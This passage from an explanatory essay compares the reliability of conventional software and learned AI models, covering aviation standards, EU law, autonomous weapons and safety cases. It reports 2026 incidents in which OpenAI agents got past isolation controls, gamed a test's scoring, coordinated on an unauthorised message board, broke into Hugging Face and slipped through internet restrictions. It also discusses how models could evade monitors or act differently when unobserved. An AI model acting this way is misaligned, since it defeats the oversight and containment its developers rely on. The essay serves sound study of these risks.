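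These are ordinary program faults, and engineers could correct each of them, but the model made them hard to notice. If one of eight servers ran a faulty copy of the refund program and refused a refund on a £40 kettle after 15 days, anyone who knew the rule could see that something had broken. There is no such rule for a helpful answer, and a language model gives some bad answers even when everything is working.

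Suppose a model normally answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, but a faulty server that handles 1 per cent of requests answers only 50 per cent of them correctly. Overall accuracy falls to 89.6 per cent. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point, which hides the drop. The test would need about 22,500 questions for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation. Yet a customer whose requests keep going to the faulty server gets wrong answers half the time.

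The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice the faults itself. On 12 September, more than a month after the first complaints, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes. Ten minutes earlier, it had reported that one of the faults also affected another model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

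In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

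OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at the company for a total of six days: two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring software accept it.

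The message board changed the kind of system OpenAI was running. Separate agents can't affect each other, so in Perrow's terms their interactions are linear and loosely coupled. A shared board lets one agent's discovery spread to all the others within minutes. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding some way to cheat, so that a tester who studied only single agents would see almost nothing to worry about. Among 1,200 separate agents, about one will find the cheat on average. With a shared board, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 1,200 can use it, because only one has to find it.

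For the same reason, nobody can calculate how often such a model misbehaves by treating the incident as 1,200 independent trials. The agents also didn't all behave alike. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* quotes the reasoning of an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

Part of the explanation is ordinary security failure, and the other part concerns the models' training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents exploited weaknesses in shared systems and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour first emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developers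 intended. Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a news summary, says OpenAI's report found that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other.

This is plausible, because if a cheat earns a high score, training will favour whatever led to the cheat. But according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether the developer can trace such misbehaviour to particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would deal with its causes. These central questions could take weeks or months to answer.

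There is also some doubt about how much outsiders could find out in six days. The LessWrong commenter criticised OpenAI's terms of access as extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in METR's report.

### How the explanations differ

Hager's explanation of the Tyler accidents passed a demanding test, since he could produce the malfunction at will. It also led the physicist in Chicago to the same error in a different machine. The explanation of the GPT-4o update is less exact. A developer who knows that training put "too much weight on short-term feedback" can predict what sort of change to expect, but not its size or which conversations it will affect. Someone could test this explanation by training the model with and without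 the extra feedback and comparing the results, much as Betley's group did with insecure code.

Explanations of software failures tend to end at a step that someone can correct, while explanations of model failures end partly at training pressures that people infer from behaviour. Claude's decline in 2025 was an exception, because it involved a learned model but was traced to three bugs, one of them in a compiler. The kind of explanation depends on which part of a product failed, and most of the parts around a model are conventional programs.

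Horizon is an exception among deterministic programs. Correcting every defect in its code would have prevented false shortfalls, but the defects don't explain why the Post Office went on prosecuting people for fifteen years. That explanation involves a legal rule, the Post Office's interests and what its staff chose not to look into, and investigators have to infer much of it from letters and testimony. Similarly, Leveson and Turner could describe the Therac-25's faulty routine in detail, but they had to infer most of what they knew about how AECL developed and managed its software.

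A readable system is also not always easier to fix, because going back to an earlier version works if that version is known to be good, whether or not anyone can read it. OpenAI dealt with the immediate problem by going back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, without having to know exactly which change had caused the flattery. Knight's engineers also went back to an earlier version, but this made things worse because that version contained Power Peg.

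Being able to read a system helps more in finding the same fault elsewhere. A broker that learns what happened at Knight can search its own servers for code it no longer uses and check which flags would start it. A company that learns about the GPT-4o update knows to test for flattery, but it has no reliable way to search a model's weights for everything else users' approval may have encouraged.

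## What evidence engineers and lawmakers accept

How people control a system depends on what they can predict about it. Someone who can read a program can correct the line that is wrong. A shop manager can't do that with a large model, but if she knows that it pays out wrongly in one case in 100, she can work out what the mistakes will cost and decide whether to accept them. If she doesn't know the error rate, she can still limit each payment to £100. The aviation industry settled long ago which predictions it would accept for conventional programs, and it is now trying to adapt its rules to learned models.

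### What DO-178C requires

Manufacturers usually get approval for aircraft software by following DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. The number of objectives engineers have to meet ranges from 71 at level A, where a failure could bring the aircraft down, to none at level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

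Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all code back to a requirement. In the refund program, the requirement "refuse anything 30 or more days old" and line 1 trace to each other. Engineers must remove any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. If they keep code for another configuration, they must show that nothing can switch it on by accident. Knight Capital's forgotten Power Peg code would have failed this check.

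Engineers also have to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. They write the tests from the requirements, so if no test reaches a line, either a test or a requirement is missing or the line has no purpose. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For `(days < 30) and (price < 100)`, three tests are enough. A £40 purchase made 15 days ago gets a refund, changing only the age to 45 days gives a refusal, and so does changing only the price to £150.

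Neither demand is much use when applied to weights. The 30-day requirement can't be traced to any particular number in the refund network, because h1 and h2 both mix age with price. Coverage is too easy to achieve, since testing a single purchase runs all six lines. Counting each max(0, ...) as a decision hardly helps, because the 15-day-old kettle leaves h1 and h2 at zero and the £150 television returned after 45 days makes both positive. The network handles both purchases correctly, so it passes tests that cover every statement and both outcomes of every decision, but it still gets the coat wrong.

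Coverage is informative for a program because a branch usually handles all its cases the same way, so a test of one case is some evidence about the others. A network's units don't divide up the cases in this way. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute called neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising it produced tests that detected fewer defects.

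Like a formal proof, DO-178C doesn't help when the requirements are wrong. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes by pushing the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and it was largely doing what its requirements stated.

### Twelve pictures of a No Entry sign

DO-178C, the guidelines for aviation software, deliberately avoids failure probabilities and relies on a rigorous process to find mistakes, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. Only hardware gets a numerical target, and Pai proposes setting one for learned components too. Once a network has stopped learning, it misreads the same images every time, so its probability of failure depends on how often those images appear. Ladkin and colleagues made the same argument about failures of ordinary programs.

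Pai's example is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each of 12 camera images, and a little ordinary code confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six. Failing to warn counts as a minor failure, because the pilots should be watching for signs themselves. Pai takes the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations from an earlier safety analysis.

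He then works backwards to the network. Suppose it misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images. The system fails if there are seven or more misses:

P(missed sign) = sum over i from 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 - p)^(12 - i)

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p at 0.1, the result is about 0.00005, or one sign in 20,000, which is four times better than the limit. With p at about 0.124, the system only just meets it. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten is therefore good enough for this job, and most of the reliability comes from the six-out-of-twelve rule that a person wrote.

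Pai also calculates how many test images would show that the network is this good. The measured miss rate should be close to the true one, and he allows an error of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. A standard inequality gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2 × 0.012²)

where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. With δ at 0.001, n is 26,393. The images have to be independent of each other and representative of what the camera will see.

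The weakest point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent. Pai defends it, but the images show the same sign within a few seconds. Suppose low sun hides the sign from the network in all 12 images on one taxi operation in 100. The system then misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit, although the network's average miss rate could still be below 10 per cent. Tests on single images wouldn't reveal this. Testers would have to run whole approaches to a sign, and would need about 15,000 without a failure.

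The industry is still writing its guidelines for learned components, so Pai's method is only a proposal. Draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency moves much of the traceability from code to data. Engineers describe the conditions in which the component will work, such as weather and lighting, and show that the training and test data cover them.

### Thirty thousand clean runs

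The figure of 15,000 comes from the rule that, after n independent runs without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n such runs without a failure is (1 - p)^n, or roughly e^(-pn), which drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed |
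|---|---|
| under 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| under 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| under 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the claim of one in 10,000 would then need some 47,000 runs.

The rule works for any system, but only if the tests resemble how the system is used. Thirty thousand requests made by rewording 300 are not 30,000 independent runs. If the shop takes its test requests from last year's chats, the result doesn't cover customers who have since read on a forum that the model gives in to shouting.

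Testing directly for the most dangerous failures would take too long to be practical. Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing that directly would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 342 years, and strictly speaking the test would have to start again whenever somebody changed the software.

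Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out this argument in 1993. They pointed out that it still applies when several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority result. Such a system fails only if most of the versions fail together, which would be very rare if their failures were independent. But showing that degree of independence takes as much testing as showing the reliability directly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found in an experiment that programs written separately often failed on the same inputs.

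Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also in 1993, examined how much confidence a successful test justifies. For someone who starts with no particular view about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours. Being much more confident requires good evidence from outside the test, such as the simplicity of the design or the record of similar programs. They considered several kinds of such evidence and found none strong enough to support a figure of one in a billion.

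Both papers were about conventional software, but their arguments apply regardless of who or what wrote the function. Engineers can supplement tests of a program with traceability, code reviews and sometimes a proof, though this extra evidence is hard to quantify. They have little except tests when they assess a large learned model.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) mentions an architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for a failure rate of 10^-8 per hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours without a failure. A million customers' cars could log those hours in less than a year, but that would mean testing the system on customers.

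### Ordinary code around a model

When nobody can show that a model is reliable enough, engineers can limit what its mistakes do. In the shop, the model might read the conversation and propose an order number and an amount, which go to a few lines of ordinary code:

```
order = find(proposed_number)
if order is missing or already refunded: refuse
if days_since(order) >= 30: refuse
pay min(proposed_amount, order.price, 100) to order.card
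```

A £100 limit caps every payment whatever the model proposes, but it doesn't ensure that the right customer gets the money. Refunding only the card used for the purchase helps, though the model still chooses which order to refund. If a customer gives a neighbour's order number, or the model copies a digit wrongly, the wrong person gets the refund. Making customers log in would prevent that mistake.

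The program can guarantee only what it can check against records that the model cannot change. Code cannot establish whether the kettle was broken when it arrived. Each check takes a decision away from the model, and the decisions left are mostly the ones the shop wanted a model for.

Engineers used this arrangement long before language models. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described machines with two controllers. A complex controller runs the machine while it stays within limits that engineers have analysed, and a simple, well-understood one takes over when the machine is about to leave those limits. This requires a safe fallback. The shop can pass a difficult case to a member of staff, but a car at speed can't simply hand over to a sleeping driver.

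Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 and found four ways organisations come to trust systems involving generative AI: operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. A consultant on underwater vehicles, whose customer wanted autonomous operation at the press of one button, described this as a project to break down into 250 testable parts. A practitioner at a software-services firm called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant validation. At a government ministry, 94 per cent of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the policies.

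Bosch and colleagues' main claim is that trustworthiness depends on how well an organisation's checks fit the authority it gives to AI, so an organisation can have too many checks as well as too few. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. They chose their interviewees for variety, so the interviews are better evidence of what practices exist than of how well those practices work.

In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), the software developer Steven Sklar argues that only the result has to be exact. He writes that programmers have always reached the same result in different ways, so it doesn't matter if a model writes different code each time. He recommends having models build conventional tools for precise, tested operations, then letting agents call them.

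This is right when someone can check the result, as with a program that has to pass a good set of tests. It is less convincing for an agent that acts in the world, because how the agent pursues its goal can have side effects. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while trying to get a good score on a test. A reliable tool also doesn't ensure that the agent uses it only when it should. If the agent mistakenly told the payment code above to refund the neighbour's kettle, the code would do so every time.

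### The European definition of an AI system

Lawmakers have to decide which systems count as AI before they can demand evidence about them. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system must have some autonomy. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a model with fixed weights qualifies. Recital 12, part of the Act's opening explanatory text, excludes systems that carry out operations automatically based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

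The refund program is therefore outside the definition, and the refund network is probably inside it, because training set the weights. The definition depends on where the rules came from rather than on whether anyone can predict what they will do. If a person chose the weights for the same six lines by hand, that network would be outside the definition on the recital's wording, even though the computer would perform the same operations.

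The European Commission published guidelines in February 2025 on how to apply the definition. They are not binding, but they deal with several borderline cases:

| System | Inside the definition? | Can people foresee its output? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts and filters records | no | yes |
| A forecast that always gives the past average | no | yes |
| A chess program with hand-written scoring rules | no | rarely, without running it |
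| A diagnosis system that reasons from doctors' encoded knowledge | yes | often, by following the rules |
| A spam filter trained on examples | yes | usually, but not in every case |

The chess program and the diagnosis system show that the legal definition of AI has little to do with how predictable a system is. The diagnosis system counts as AI because it draws conclusions from encoded knowledge, which Recital 12 treats as a form of inference. The guidelines are least clear about logistic regression, a simple trained formula that banks use to score borrowers. One passage can be read as placing it outside the definition, yet the Act lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses of AI.

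A definition based on predictability would have been hard to apply, since lawmakers would have had to specify who makes the prediction and how accurate it must be. It is easier to establish where the rules came from, because developers have records of it. The drawback is that the Act doesn't cover conventional programs, even those that do serious harm. It probably wouldn't cover Horizon, whose faults contributed to the convictions of sub-postmasters.

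For high-risk systems, the Act requires record-keeping, human oversight, and testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It therefore allows statistical evidence of the kind Pai derives for the No Entry sign, but sets no maximum failure rate.

### Unpredictable weapons

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. It would allow others within limits on their targets, area and duration. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it argues that users will probably not know who or what these weapons will strike, or when and where.

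A weapon's effects have to be predictable, and they depend on its surroundings as much as on its software. Anyone can understand how a landmine works, but the soldier who lays it can't know who will step on it. A weapon that uses a learned model to recognise ships may have more predictable effects than a landmine if it can search only an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes. Like the cap on refunds, such limits restrict the harm that a mistake can cause.

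The hard question is how much prediction is sufficient. A commander may know that a weapon attacks only tanks and that it correctly identified 300 out of 300 on a test range. By the 3/n rule, its error rate there is probably below 1 per cent. But the enemy will disguise its tanks, and civilians may drive tractors nearby, so the test result is a poor guide to its error rate in battle. Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, and the United States has argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. The American argument has some merit, because soldiers are unpredictable too. But to show that a weapon does better than soldiers, its makers would need evidence from real fighting, where testing is hardest.

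States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft text from early 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the experts' list of agreed elements in August. That month the ICRC and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly warned that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was already well under way, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

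The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that 128 countries have ratified the convention, which works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible.

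### Safety cases for training runs

In some industries, a company has to argue that its own system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for both developing and releasing the most advanced models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training favours whatever scores well. It wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star".

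OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training cover how developers train a model to behave, confine it and monitor it. Bu Shuqing gives a full account of them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case for a training run must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

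Much of the evidence that engineers and lawmakers accept is that developers followed a rigorous process, such as the one in DO-178C, the aviation software standard. It also requires someone other than the author to check the most critical work. Decades of flights support the belief that such a process produces safe aviation software, but there is no such record for the training runs that produce learned models.

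A safety case for training is harder to make than one for a finished product. Training changes the weights, so the final model doesn't exist when people write the case. They must either forecast how the model will behave or argue that the safeguards will hold however it behaves. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that developers could use: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the controls on it are strong enough, it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

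To argue that a model won't be able to cause a catastrophe, developers would have to predict what skills it will have at the end of the training run. They can predict its loss well but its skills much less well, and nobody predicted emergent misalignment. Smaller runs provide some evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed its largest planned run while it studied models from smaller-scale training. But this evidence is limited, because the large run is worthwhile only if it produces abilities that the small ones didn't.

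OpenAI relies mainly on controls. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it says that it now uses safety cases, trains frontier models without live internet access, and cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. This is sensible, since the containment is conventional software and engineers can repair the gaps they find. But the tests use current models, and the containment must also hold against future ones. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, an agent found a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

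Monitoring is supposed to catch what gets through. Suppose testers plant 300 escape attempts and the monitor detects them all. By the 3/n rule, it might still miss up to 1 per cent of such attempts. If the new model makes ten real attempts during the run, the chance that at least one goes undetected could be almost 10 per cent. This estimate assumes that the model's own attempts resemble the planted ones, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it detects no sign of monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should therefore track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

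Outside assessors are also looking for evidence that models are trustworthy. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including the AI safety group Apollo Research. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because if a model can subvert its developers without showing signs in its reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence. The fourth claim is harder to defend now that OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

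Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubts that meeting them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the approach consists of listing known dangers. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Attempts are more common than successes, so counting them would also give better evidence of the underlying rate. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned over its reliance on "trial and error". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he thinks current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment.

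In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Past runs can't establish a useful limit. Even 30 large training runs without a catastrophe would show only that the chance per run is probably below about 10 per cent, assuming the next run is like the earlier ones. A safety case could still be useful without a number, because it makes developers state in advance why they expect a run to be safe. Colleagues can then challenge the argument, and an incident can prove it wrong. OpenAI's version of a safety case is effective only if the people with vetoes use them, and they all work for OpenAI, which has an interest in producing the model.

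OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that all companies should prove their safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability. The Greek news site InfoCom reported on 1 December that they would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with Chinchilla's forecast loss of 1.97 has a perplexity of about 7.2. Like the loss, perplexity is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI has published its models' perplexities, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.
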